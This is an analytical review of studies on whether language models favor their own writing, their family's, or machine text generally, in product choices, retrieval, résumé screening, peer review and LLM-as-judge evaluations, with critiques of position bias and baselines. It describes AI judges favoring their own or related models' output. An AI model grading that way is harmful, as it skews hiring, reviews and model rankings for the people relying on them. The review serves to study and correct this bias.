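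Some of the noise in the film results comes from one cell, in which GPT-3.5 chose between GPT-4's film summaries and the human ones. The repository has three runs of this cell. GPT-3.5 failed to make a clear choice in 22, 94 and 142 of the 500 trials, and the share for GPT-4's text rose from 54% to 66% to 70%. The published figure is 70%. Most repeated cells varied far less, with a median spread of 1.2 points between runs. Averaging each cell's runs left the film premium at 0.054, so the choice of run doesn't explain that result.

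### Position bias

Each selector judged every pair in both orders, so choosing by position pulls its rate toward 50%. If a model relied on position more when its own text was in the pair, that could hide an extra preference for that text, and relying on position less could create the appearance of one.

Żatuchin examined the 27 runs that recorded which position the selector chose. Selectors saw each item in both orders, so one that picked the same position both times was choosing by order rather than content. They did this on 8% to 84% of the items in a run, with a median of 40%. Llama took the first option 92% of the time when choosing on Mixtral's product descriptions. GPT-3.5 took the second option nine times in ten in one run with GPT-4's film summaries, but split its choices almost evenly in another run on the same day. Dropping the items that selectors had chosen by order changed a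 cell's rate by 14.5 points on average and by as much as 42.

Raw selection rates can be misleading when the order of the options affects a model's choices. Llama picked its own product descriptions over the sellers' text 63% of the time, while the other four selectors picked them about 83% of the time. But order decided 72% of the items for Llama and 26% for the others. Among the items that content decided, the published figures imply that Llama chose its own text about 96% of the time and the others chose it about 94% of the time. The arithmetic for Llama is 0.72 × 50% + 0.28 × 96% ≈ 63%. Mixtral appeared to pick its own descriptions 12 points more often than the others did, but the difference vanished once the order-driven items were excluded.

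Only four generator rows had complete enough position data for this comparison. Across them, the average difference between a model's rate for its own text and the other selectors' rates was −0.026 with all items and −0.025 with only the content-driven ones. Order decided 42% of items when a model was choosing on its own text and 41% when other models were. Żatuchin concludes that position bias changes individual cells a lot but does not affect the difference between a model's rate for its own text and the other selectors' rates.

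That is probably right, but the evidence is thin. The average barely moved because a 21-point rise for Llama's text offset falls for the other generators' text. Repeating the analysis in log-odds across all 75 cells is more reassuring, since log-odds should better handle rates compressed toward 50%. It gives a pooled premium of +0.049 (*p* = 0.27), or about 1 percentage point around a rate of 70%.

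### The only pair of related models

Only two of the five models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, share a developer, so each table has just two cells in which one model's choices involve text by another from the same family. Using these cells, Żatuchin estimated a family effect of −0.012 for products, −0.016 for papers and −0.039 for films, or −0.022 overall (*p* = 0.72).

Two cells per table are far too few to conclude that the two models disfavor each other's text, though the results lean slightly that way. In the film table, one of the two is the erratic cell described above. The design also can't separate the effect of the models' shared developer from the effect of their difference in size. These results therefore don't contradict Awuni and colleagues, who found family effects of 3.4 to 8.4 points across four families of judges.

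### When the model's own text repeats its own belief

An older experiment with the same crossed layout gives a much larger premium. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, gave a model a question and two passages in random order. One was about 100 words from Wikipedia, and the other was of similar length and written by a model for that question. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 each read passages by all four.

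The passages supported different answers, so the researchers could tell which passage each reply came from. For the crossed table, they kept only questions that the model reading the passages had answered correctly from the Wikipedia passage alone and incorrectly from the machine-written one alone. Following the machine-written passage was therefore always a mistake, which isn't necessarily true of choosing a product with a machine-written description. The models made this mistake most of the time, and GPT-4 answered only 18% of these questions correctly when it read its own passages alongside the Wikipedia ones.

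One question from a similar trivia set was which city served as Pakistan's capital between 1959 and 1967. GPT-3.5's own passage named Karachi in almost the same words as the question, while the Wikipedia passage said the capital had first moved temporarily to Rawalpindi. GPT-3.5 incorrectly answered Karachi instead of Rawalpindi.

Tan and colleagues measure the preference as

$$\mathrm{DiffGR}=\frac{\rho_{\mathrm{gen}}-\rho_{\mathrm{ret}}}{\rho_{\mathrm{gen}}+\rho_{\mathrm{ret}}}$$

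where ρ_gen and ρ_ret are the shares of replies that match the answer from the machine-written and the retrieved passage. When Żatuchin applied the two-way model to these results, γ came out at +0.148. The *p*-value was 1/24, or 0.042, the lowest that four models allow.

DiffGR runs from −1 to 1, a scale twice as wide as that of a choice rate, so this 0.148 has to be halved before comparing it with the 0.019 from the choice experiments. The premium is then 7.4 share points, about four times the other estimate rather than eight.

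Much of a model's apparent preference for its own text extends to text from related models. Of the replies that matched one of the two passages, about 80% followed the machine passage when the reader had written it, compared with 78% when the other model in its family had and 70% when a model from the other family had. Llama 2 7B followed the larger Llama's passages more than its own. When Żatuchin fitted a separate family term, it was nearly as large as the own-model term (+0.163 against +0.203 on the DiffGR scale). With only two families, though, the family term had a *p*-value of 0.17.

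A model may also prefer its own passage because it tends to repeat what the model would have answered anyway. Tan and colleagues tested this by keeping only questions on which the model's answer without any passage differed from the answers in both passages. The preference for machine passages remained strong. The same subtraction on these filtered results gives a premium of 0.104, or 5.2 share points, so agreement with prior belief may explain part of the premium, but apparently not all of it. The family pattern also remained, with preference rates of roughly 79% for the reader's own passages, 77% for those of a model in the same family and 72% for the other family's. Swapping the labels of the two Llama models would give a slightly larger premium than the true labels do, so the evidence that a model favors its own text in particular, rather than its family's, is weak.

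The cells in this table also cover different questions, because the filter depended on both the reader and the generator. GPT-4 answered 763 questions with its own passages but 1,627 with Llama 2 7B's. If some sets of questions were harder than others, the generator and selector effects wouldn't fully cancel. The estimates from the choice experiments are more trustworthy in this respect, because nearly all their cells cover the same items.

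Some of the general preference came from how the passages were cut. Retrieval systems usually split articles into pieces of fixed length, so a Wikipedia passage may begin or end in the middle of a thought, while a model writes a complete passage. When Tan and colleagues had models write longer passages and cut them off in the same way, the rate at which Llama 2 13B followed its own passages fell from about 80% to 61%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 88% to 74%. The preference also tended to be stronger when the machine passage resembled the question more closely than the Wikipedia passage did.

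### Crossed designs with newer models

The premium estimates apply only to the five older models in the choice experiments. Two recent studies provide some evidence about newer models, but neither has models choose between human-written and machine-written versions of the same item.

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then scored the letters from 1 to 10. The judges broadly agreed on which models wrote the better letters for a given candidate, with an average rank correlation of 0.63. The correlation fell to 0.27 when the judges also saw the candidate's CV, which made the letter matter less to the score. These newer models therefore also seem to share preferences,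 but the study included no human-written letters, so it can't measure a preference for machine text over human text.

When the judges could see the CV, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average for all writers. GPT-5-mini scored its own 0.19 above, Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.14 above, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no difference. Pagan and colleagues call this self-preference, but the figures still include the letters' general appeal, like the 85% in the invented example. On average, the nine judges scored letters by DeepSeek V4 Flash 0.10 points above their usual level, and letters by GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash each 0.12 above. Subtracting that appeal leaves about 0.12 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 0.07 for GPT-5-mini and 0.02 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These amounts are small on a ten-point scale, but a single average would hide the differences between models.

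In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), three models judged replies by 25 recent models to simulated users in a suicide or self-harm crisis, using criteria written by clinicians. One of the judges, Llama 4 Maverick, was also among the 25. A second panel with no judge in common ranked the 25 models almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). Favoritism by the original judges is therefore unlikely to have changed the ranking much, but this check can't measure how much a judge favors its own replies. The first panel decided each criterion by majority vote, which would dilute any one judge's favoritism, and a yes-or-no checklist leaves much less room for preferences about writing style than a choice between two product descriptions does.

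## Résumé screening and peer review by language models

Hiring is a good setting for studying both kinds of preference, because applicants and employers may well use the same model. Xu and colleagues took 2,245 résumés that job seekers in 24 occupations had written for LiveCareer.com, a résumé-building site, before language models were in wide use. They changed only the executive summary, the short paragraph in which applicants introduce themselves. Nine models, from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, each used the rest of the résumé to write a new summary of 30 to 80 words, about the usual length of the human ones.

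Each model then compared its own summary with the applicant's, presented in random order without the rest of the résumé, and chose which candidate had the stronger résumé. Eight of the nine models favored their own summaries, by 26 to 98 percentage points. A gap of 82 points, for example, means that a model picked its own summary in 91% of pairs and the applicant's in 9%.

### Wording or content

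The two summaries often differed in more than style. In their own summary, one applicant asked for a customer service job that would suit a "friendly and outgoing attitude". GPT-4o's summary of the same person listed a degree from Ohio State University, fluency in English and Twi, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. All of that came from the résumé, but the screening model was given only the summaries. A human recruiter with the same information might also have picked GPT-4o's version, whatever its style.

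Xu and colleagues tried to adjust for quality with a regression. It controls for features such as length, tone, pronoun use and similarity to the rest of the résumé, and estimates a coefficient β for the model's own summary. The remaining preference is

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{1+e^{\beta}}-\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta}}$$

which is the difference in selection rates for two summaries that match on every measured feature. For GPT-4o, β was 2.305, which gives 82%. The six stronger models ranged from 67 to 82%. (A 2025 conference abstract by Xu and colleagues gave 68 to 92%, which these figures replace.) Mistral-7B came out at 28%, and the smallest Llama showed no preference.

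These controls measure only roughly how many qualifications a summary mentions. A follow-up experiment addresses this better by having the models polish the applicants' own summaries, with instructions not to add or remove anything. GPT-4o's β fell to 1.065, or 49%, and the six stronger models ranged from 47 to 69%. Extra content therefore probably explains part of the original result, but a large preference remains without it.

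The other adjustment used human judgments. Eighteen annotators recruited online each compared 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. Xu and colleagues then tested whether, among the summaries people had judged the better of the pair, a model picked its own more often than the human ones. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own text even when the annotators preferred the applicant's. But the annotators had a link to the full résumé and judged which summary represented it better, while the models judged which candidate was stronger, so some of the disagreement may come from the different questions.

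These results don't show whether the models favor machine-written text in general or only their own, because in every comparison with a human summary, the model doing the choosing had written the machine summary. For example, Xu and colleagues never had GPT-4o choose between DeepSeek's summary and the applicant's.

Xu and colleagues' hiring simulation has the same gap. In each run, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.3 chose four finalists from ten summaries, five written by applicants and five that the same model had written for those applicants. Averaged over the three models, the machine-written versions were 23 to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with agriculture near the bottom of that range and sales and accounting near the top. Xu and colleagues don't say how they calculated these percentages. If 60% means that machine-written versions were chosen 1.6 times as often as the applicants'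 own, they took about 2.5 of the four places. If it means that their share of the shortlist was 60 percentage points larger, they took 3.2.

They describe this as an advantage for applicants who use the same model as the employer. However, no applicant in the simulation used a different model, so the simulation can't show that using the employer's model is better than using another.

### Models choosing between each other's summaries

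Xu and colleagues also had three of the models choose between their own summaries and another model's. The table shows each selector's preference for the first text in each row, as a difference in selection rates in percentage points. A minus sign means the selector picked the second text more often. Several of the adjusted figures come from applying the formula above to the published coefficients.

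| Texts compared | New summaries | New summaries, with controls | Polished summaries, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's over GPT-4o's | DeepSeek +28, GPT-4o +39 | DeepSeek +12, GPT-4o +18 | DeepSeek +23, GPT-4o +21 |
| DeepSeek's over Llama's | DeepSeek +69, Llama +7 | DeepSeek +16, Llama −2 | DeepSeek +8, Llama −6 |
| GPT-4o's over Llama's | GPT-4o +45, Llama −2 | GPT-4o +5, Llama +3 | GPT-4o −25, Llama −33 |

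With the new summaries, GPT-4o picked DeepSeek's text over its own by 39 points, while DeepSeek picked its own text over GPT-4o's by 28. If each model favored its own text, DeepSeek's margin should have been the larger of the two. The two models seem to share a preference for DeepSeek's summaries, or DeepSeek wrote better ones.

The comparison between DeepSeek and Llama looks more like favoritism. DeepSeek favored its own summaries over Llama's by 69 points, while Llama favored DeepSeek's by only 7. But Llama may be bad at telling machine-written summaries apart, since its choices between its own text and GPT-4o's were also nearly even. It still favored its own summaries over human ones by 79 points after controls, so it wasn't choosing at random in general. Together, these results fit a general preference for machine-written text. Position bias could produce the same pattern if Llama relied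 on order whenever two texts were similar. Xu and colleagues randomized the order but didn't show each pair in both orders, so their data can't rule this out.

Llama favored its own polished summaries over GPT-4o's by 33 points. Xu and colleagues call this substantial self-preference, but GPT-4o also favored Llama's summaries, by 25 points. DeepSeek and Llama were the only pair in which each model preferred its own polished summaries to the other's, both by less than 10 points.

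The table also allows a rough estimate of the own-model premium. In each cell, subtracting the second model's lean from the first's removes any appeal the texts have for both models. The remaining gap includes both models' favoritism and is on a scale twice as wide as a selection rate, so dividing it by four gives the average premium in share points. Across the three pairs, the premium is about 8 points for the new summaries without controls, 1 point with controls, and 2 points for the polished summaries with controls. The two adjusted figures are close to the 2 points that Żatuchin found in the crossed choice experiments. They could be too low, though, because a model may favor its own text for the features that the controls remove.

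Measured against the human annotations, none of the three models significantly favored its own text over another model's. But the sample was so small that the 95% interval for Llama against GPT-4o ran from −22% to +47%, so the annotations add little here.

### Two remedies

Xu and colleagues suspect that models favor their own summaries because they can implicitly recognize them, and tested two remedies aimed at this ability. In one, they told the models to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the résumés and to judge only the quality of the content. This reduced the models' preference for their own summaries over human ones from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o, from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 and from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-V3.

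This shows that the preference responds to instructions, but not that self-recognition causes it. The instruction mentions AI in general, so it should also restrain a model that favors machine text from any source. It could also work just by directing the model's attention to content.

The other remedy added two small Llama models to form a panel that decided by majority vote. The preference fell to 30% for GPT-4o, 23% for Llama 3.3 and 29% for DeepSeek-V3. Xu and colleagues chose the small models because they expected them to be worse at recognizing text, but two models voting at random would achieve most of this reduction. They would both vote against the main model in a quarter of pairs and overturn its choice. If the main model picks its own summary in 91% of pairs, the panel would pick that summary in 0.91 × 75% + 0.09 × 25% ≈ 70.5% of pairs, which cuts the preference from 82% to 41%.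 The actual reductions were somewhat larger, perhaps because the small models slightly favored the human summaries or because of how the regression adjusts for features. Random voters would also halve every other preference, including one for better-qualified applicants, so they would make an employer's screening less accurate.

### What makes a cover letter popular

Pagan and colleagues measured 19 features of the cover letters to find out why their nine judges broadly agreed on which models wrote the best ones. They estimated how much each judge rewarded each feature. All nine rewarded letters that closely matched the job advertisement in meaning, and on average this mattered nearly three times as much as readability, the next most important feature.

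GPT-4o-mini's letters matched the job advertisements most closely, and they were among the most preferred when judges saw only the letter. But as a judge, GPT-4o-mini rewarded this match less than any other model did. Its letters did well mainly because they fit the other judges' preferences.

DeepSeek V3.2's rankings are slight evidence against a strong family effect. When given the CV as well as the letters, it ranked letters by OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini furthest above the midpoint and those by DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model from its own developer, near the bottom. But all the judges tended to rank DeepSeek-R1-8B's letters low, so weaker writing is enough to explain their position.

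Using a generally popular model can matter for applicants even when they don't know which model the employer uses. Pagan and colleagues simulated shortlisting 25 of 50 applicants, giving the stronger half letters by one model and the weaker half letters by another. In the worst pairing, the stronger applicants used Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About two of the 25 stronger applicants lost their places because of the difference in models. Adding letters displaced roughly as many when everyone used the same model.

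### Papers and proposals

Peer review tests for a general preference better, because several experiments include human texts and use reviewer models that wrote none of the machine texts. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) matched 100 human papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, with 100 papers that DeepSeek models wrote from the same keywords. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed all 200.

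All three reviewer models gave the machine-written papers higher average scores on a ten-point scale, by 0.33, 0.17 and 0.14 points respectively. Older DeepSeek models had written these papers, so no reviewer was scoring its own text. If models favored text from their own family, DeepSeek-V4-Pro should have given the machine-written papers the largest advantage, but GPT-5.5 did. This is a weak test of family effects, though, because only one reviewer was related to the models that wrote the papers.

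The machine papers also differed in substance. The DeepSeek models predicted the results without running any experiments, and the researchers capped each claimed improvement at the size reported in the matched human paper. Subject matter may also have contributed, since the reviewers scored human papers about risks and limitations 0.3 to 0.5 points below other human papers that people had scored the same.

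Li and colleagues took the 15 pairs in which the machine paper had the largest lead and asked 13 people with graduate-level training to compare the papers without knowing who had written which. They preferred the human paper in 57% of judgments and the machine paper in 33%. But even an unbiased reviewer makes some errors in favor of machine papers, and choosing the largest leads favors pairs with such errors, so the results don't show how people would have judged all 100 pairs.

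A polishing test comes closer to isolating the effect of the prose. When a model rewrote 40% of each human paper's text without changing its results, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This increase is about as large as the machine papers' advantage, but the rewriting may have made the papers clearer.

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) compared one-page research proposals for eight projects. For each project, a human researcher, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a proposal using the same template. Four scientists and two newer models scored all 32 proposals from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them.

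| Proposals by | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.25 | 4.63 | 4.66 |
| Claude | 3.52 | 4.25 | 4.16 |
| DeepSeek | 3.74 | 4.53 | 4.41 |
| Human researchers | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 |

The human reviewers scored human and machine proposals about the same on average, while both models scored the machine proposals about 0.9 points higher. The two models also ranked the four groups of writers in the same order, with ChatGPT first, while the human reviewers ranked ChatGPT last.

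There is hardly any sign that the reviewers favored proposals from their own model family. The ChatGPT reviewer scored ChatGPT's proposals 0.50 points higher than Claude's, and the Claude reviewer scored them 0.38 points higher. The difference of 0.12 is small compared with the variation between projects, which had a standard deviation of about 0.4 to 0.5 points in these conditions.

The scoring rules may explain part of the shared preference. They reward detailed lists of tools and attention to risks, and the machine proposals tended to have exhaustive tool lists and a standard step for reducing risk. The human reviewers treated some of these features as signs of machine authorship, while the model reviewers may have applied the rules more literally. The models also identified the origin of all 32 proposals correctly, so they could have responded to authorship itself, though scoring the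 proposals before guessing their origin made no significant difference.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had several coding agents review 117 papers written by agents. It includes no human papers, so it can test only whether agents favor their own papers over those of other agents. Kimi Code scored every author's papers higher than any other reviewer did, and Codex scored them lowest. Kimi Code's high scores for its own papers therefore mostly reflect leniency, not self-preference.

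### Real reviews

Leniency can also look like a general preference for machine text. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analyzed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from machine-learning conferences, using word frequencies to estimate which papers and reviews had substantial help from a language model. In the ICLR data, scores from model-assisted reviews were higher than those from other reviews by 0.25 points for ordinary papers and 0.63 points for model-assisted papers, an apparent preference of 0.38 points for model-assisted papers.

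Much of the apparent favor toward model-assisted papers disappeared when reviews of the same paper were compared, falling to 0.10 points (*p* = 0.058) among the 10,945 papers reviewed both with and without model assistance. Model-assisted reviews were more lenient toward weak papers in general, and model-assisted papers were more common among weak papers, making up 6.2% of the lowest-rated group and 2.2% of the highest-rated.

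Reviews written entirely by GPT-4o show the problem more clearly, because GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7. If people give a weak paper 4 and a good one 6, a reviewer that gives both 6.5 appears to favor the weak one. Compared with human reviewers, GPT-4o seemed to favor model-assisted papers by 0.63 points across a sample of ICLR submissions. Among accepted papers, which varied less in quality, the difference was −0.04.

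Sharma and colleagues conclude that the apparent favoritism is spurious, but their data don't rule out a modest effect. For the real reviews of accepted ICLR papers, the estimated effect was +0.13 points, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.39. Their explanation also can't account for the results of Li and colleagues or Liu and colleagues, whose model reviewers scored machine texts above human ones, because a reviewer that gave everything the same score would show no such difference.

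## Language models as judges: own-model and same-family effects

Developers use language models as judges to rank chatbots, grade answers and select training data, so a judge that favored its own answers could distort all three. Studies of judges provide the strongest evidence that models favor their own text and text from their own family, but little evidence about a general preference for machine text, because nearly all of them compare models only with other models. Panickssery and colleagues included human-written summaries, but in the other main experiments below, models wrote the competing answers and people served at most as raters. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), too, eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rank one another's medical answers.

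### When a judge is right to prefer itself

A model acting as a judge may rate its own answers highly because they are good. If one model solves 90% of a set of math problems and another solves 50%, any competent judge should usually pick the first model's answers, even if the judge is the first model.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this with math problems, factual multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, which all have checkable answers. Eleven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven models, with each pair shown in both orders. The models that solved more problems picked their own answers more often, but they also judged more accurately. When only one of the two models had solved a math problem and Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer, that answer was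 correct 97% of the time.

A completely biased judge could also achieve that figure. If a model has the right answer to 97 of 100 such problems and always picks itself without reading either answer, it will pick a correct answer 97% of the time. Bias can be detected only on the problems the judge got wrong. On those, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer over a rival's right one 86% of the time in math and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models tended to do this more often than weaker ones, although they had fewer wrong answers.

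When answers can't be checked, people's votes can serve as the standard. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) used a public set of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared replies from two chatbots. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its own reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other model's. The paper measures bias as the difference between these two rates. GPT-4's was 0.52, the highest of the eight models tested.

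GPT-4 picked its own replies only about 2 percentage points more often than people did. It preferred them in 2,012 of 2,238 pairs (89.9%), while people preferred them in 1,960 (87.6%). The bias score can also be high when there is no favoritism. Suppose GPT-4's reply were better in every pair and people voted against it by mistake 12% of the time. A judge that always picked the better reply would agree with all of the votes for GPT-4 and none of the votes against it, which would give it a bias score of 1, the highest possible.

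### The judge's mistakes and other models' mistakes

A judge that picks its own wrong answer may favor itself, or it may just be unable to tell right from wrong on that question. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate these explanations by swapping in another model's answer. They start with questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer. They then find another model whose answer was also worse than the reference, and have the judge compare that answer with the reference instead. For each question, the own-model effect is

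$$P(\text{own answer over reference})-P(\text{substitute over reference})$$

where *P* is the probability that the judge votes for the first answer named, and the substitute is the other model's answer. If a judge gives its own wrong answer a 60% chance and another model's wrong answer a 55% chance, only 5 points can be favoritism toward itself.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to four earlier experiments, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen, Wei and colleagues. Only 51% of their results remained statistically significant, and on average about 10% of the measured self-preference exceeded the new baseline. The results varied widely, as this selection shows.

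| Judge | Task | Vote for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | General instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual questions | 35.5% | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Factual questions | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual questions | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

The last row comes from a rerun of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries a 49% chance and other models' inferior summaries a 67% chance, which is the opposite of self-preference. The result covers only 59 summaries, though, and GPT-5 decided which were inferior.

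The large Qwen and Llama models still favored their own wrong answers to factual questions by about 20 points. This is some of the best evidence that models prefer their own output in particular, though it rests on only 50 to 60 questions per model. Roytburg and colleagues found consistent but less precise results when they used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that a judge favors its own wrong answer because it still treats that answer as correct, but not a different wrong answer. The remaining difference presumably lies in how the models explain their answers.

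The new baseline also weakens the evidence for a proposed remedy, which is to have judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they did this. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit once they subtracted the votes for other models' wrong answers, and the Qwen models' favoritism tended to increase. Reasoning may therefore make judges more accurate in general without making them more impartial.

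### Gold judgments and a common style

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the majority verdict of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as the "gold" standard of quality. Their bias score is the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer, minus the share in which the gold judges pick it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over Llama 3.1 70B's 52.3% of the time, but the gold judges picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen's score is −2.2 points.

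In a check on 100 questions, the gold judges agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. Because the gold judges are also language models, any preference that all models share affects their verdicts too and largely cancels out of the score. The score is therefore better suited to detecting a model's preference for its own text than a general preference for machine text.

A judge can still score high on this measure because it is incompetent rather than biased. The tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points when its answers competed with those of Llama 3.1 70B, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored only 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. But a judge that chooses at random gives its own answers half the wins, however bad they are, so it would score about 42 points if the gold judges gave those answers 8% of the wins. The first row of the table above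 supports this explanation, since the tiny Qwen model gave its own inferior answers and other models' inferior answers the same chance, almost exactly 50%. Near-random judging by small models probably explains much of the disagreement with the studies that find more favoritism in large models.

Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both competing answers in the same style, either "attractive" or humorous, and then repeated the judging.

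| Judge | Bias before rewriting, in points | Bias after rewriting, in points | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base version | 18.7 | 7.2 | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base version | 3.3 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat version | 8.4 | 5.9 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, chat version | 2.0 | 1.2 | 40% |

Żatuchin summarizes the reduction as a third to a half, but the published examples range from 30% to about 60%. For the two large models, the changes are only 1 or 2 points, which is hard to measure with 500 questions. The results for the smaller models suggest that wording accounts for a good part of the effect. Some of the rest may come from the content of the answers, which the rewriting was supposed to preserve, or from the coin-flipping problem.

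Training also affects how much a model favors its own text. When Chen, Wang and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same set of conversations, the resulting models had bias scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points. The developers' own chat versions, which had different training, scored 6.1 and 7.6. Similar training presumably makes two models write more alike, so each has less of a distinctive style to favor.

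### Judges that pick against themselves

Language models acting as judges don't always favor their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer the same 100 questions. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it.

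Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones by other models. A choice counted as self-preference only if the judge picked its own answer in both presentation orders. Yang and colleagues took the rate of such choices and subtracted the rate at which the same judge picked a designated answer in both orders when two other models had written the pair. The difference was positive for eight models, negative for nine and near zero for three. It ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

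The baseline measures how decisive a judge is, but not how popular its answers are. Each pair of other models' answers counts twice, with each answer in turn as the possible winner, so the expected baseline is half the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. Claude's baseline of 0.422 means it was consistent in about 84% of those pairs. When its own answer was in the pair, it consistently picked that answer 19% of the time, so it tended to prefer the other models' answers.

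That could be a bias against its own text, or Claude's answers could be less appealing to every judge than the scores from GPT-5 and Gemini suggest. To tell which, we would need to know how often the other 19 judges picked Claude's answers in the same pairs. LongCat's result is unclear for the same reason, since its answers might be unusually popular with all the judges. The study shows that models don't all favor their own answers when quality is about equal, but its scores mix each model's preference for its own answers with the general appeal of its writing.

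Position bias also makes some of the small scores hard to interpret. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.001, but by the same calculation it picked the same answer in both orders in only about 1% of pairs. It chose almost entirely by position, so the test couldn't have detected favoritism in either direction. The paper's breakdown by type of task also doesn't fit its totals. The thinking version of Qwen3 scored 0.124 overall but 0.336 to 0.540 on the three main types, which make up 86% of the questions.

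Żatuchin mentions another negative result, by Guey and Bougault, who used a program rather than a model to check whether revised texts followed instructions. They found no self-preference in models from four families, but couldn't rule out effects smaller than 13 points.

### Favoring relatives

The evidence for family effects is more consistent. Awuni and colleagues had one judge from each of four model families compare answers to 194 questions. Each judge was given every pair of families in both orders. A judge's support for a family is the average score it gives that family's answers, where a win counts as one point, a loss as zero, and a tie or a choice that reverses with the order as half a point. The table compares each family's support from its own judge with its average support from the other three.

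| Answers by | Support from the same family's judge | Support from the other judges | Extra support, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The Yi judge favored Yi's answers by almost 8 points compared with the other judges, even though it gave them just under half of the available support.

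The average extra support was 6.7 points. This hardly changed after allowing for length, similarity in style and the judges' own estimates of quality, or after adding the verdicts of two human annotators on the pairs where they agreed. However, the annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, so smaller differences in quality could have gone unnoticed. The choice of judges mattered more, since leaving out the Qwen judge cut the average to 3.7 points.

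The evidence is also weaker than the paper's main *p*-value of 0.0002 suggests. That test treats the questions as the source of chance variation. When Awuni and colleagues shuffled the family labels, they got *p* = 0.038, which is about as low as such a test can go with only four families. Adding more families would strengthen the evidence more than adding more questions.

Awuni and colleagues state that no judge scored its own output, but their replication is hard to reconcile with this. The panel had two sizes of model from each family. The larger models judged the answers in the main run, and the smaller ones judged the same answers in the replication. Whichever size wrote the answers, some judges in one of the two runs seem to have scored their own output. The average effect was nearly identical in both runs (6.7 and 6.6 points), so it may make little difference whether a judge scores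 its own text or text from another model in its family.

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, found family effects in a very different task. Five models filled in the blanks in 3,800 medical study questions, and ten physicians marked the answers as correct or incorrect. Nine models, including the original five, then marked the same answers. As in Awuni and colleagues' design, judges are compared on identical answers, for example to test whether GPT-5.4 Mini marks GPT-5 Nano's answers more generously than judges from other families do.

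Judges were extra generous to related models in five of the six comparisons, and four of the five answering models rated their own answers more generously than unrelated judges did. Żatuchin, who cites the study under an earlier title, reports family effects of 6.6 points among the GPT models and 11.5 among the Gemma models.

Filling in a blank leaves little room for a distinctive style. A more likely explanation is that related models share errors, so that GPT-5 Nano's successors grade some of its wrong answers as correct. This would be a real grading error, but it would have little to do with the preferences in prose that the product experiments measured.

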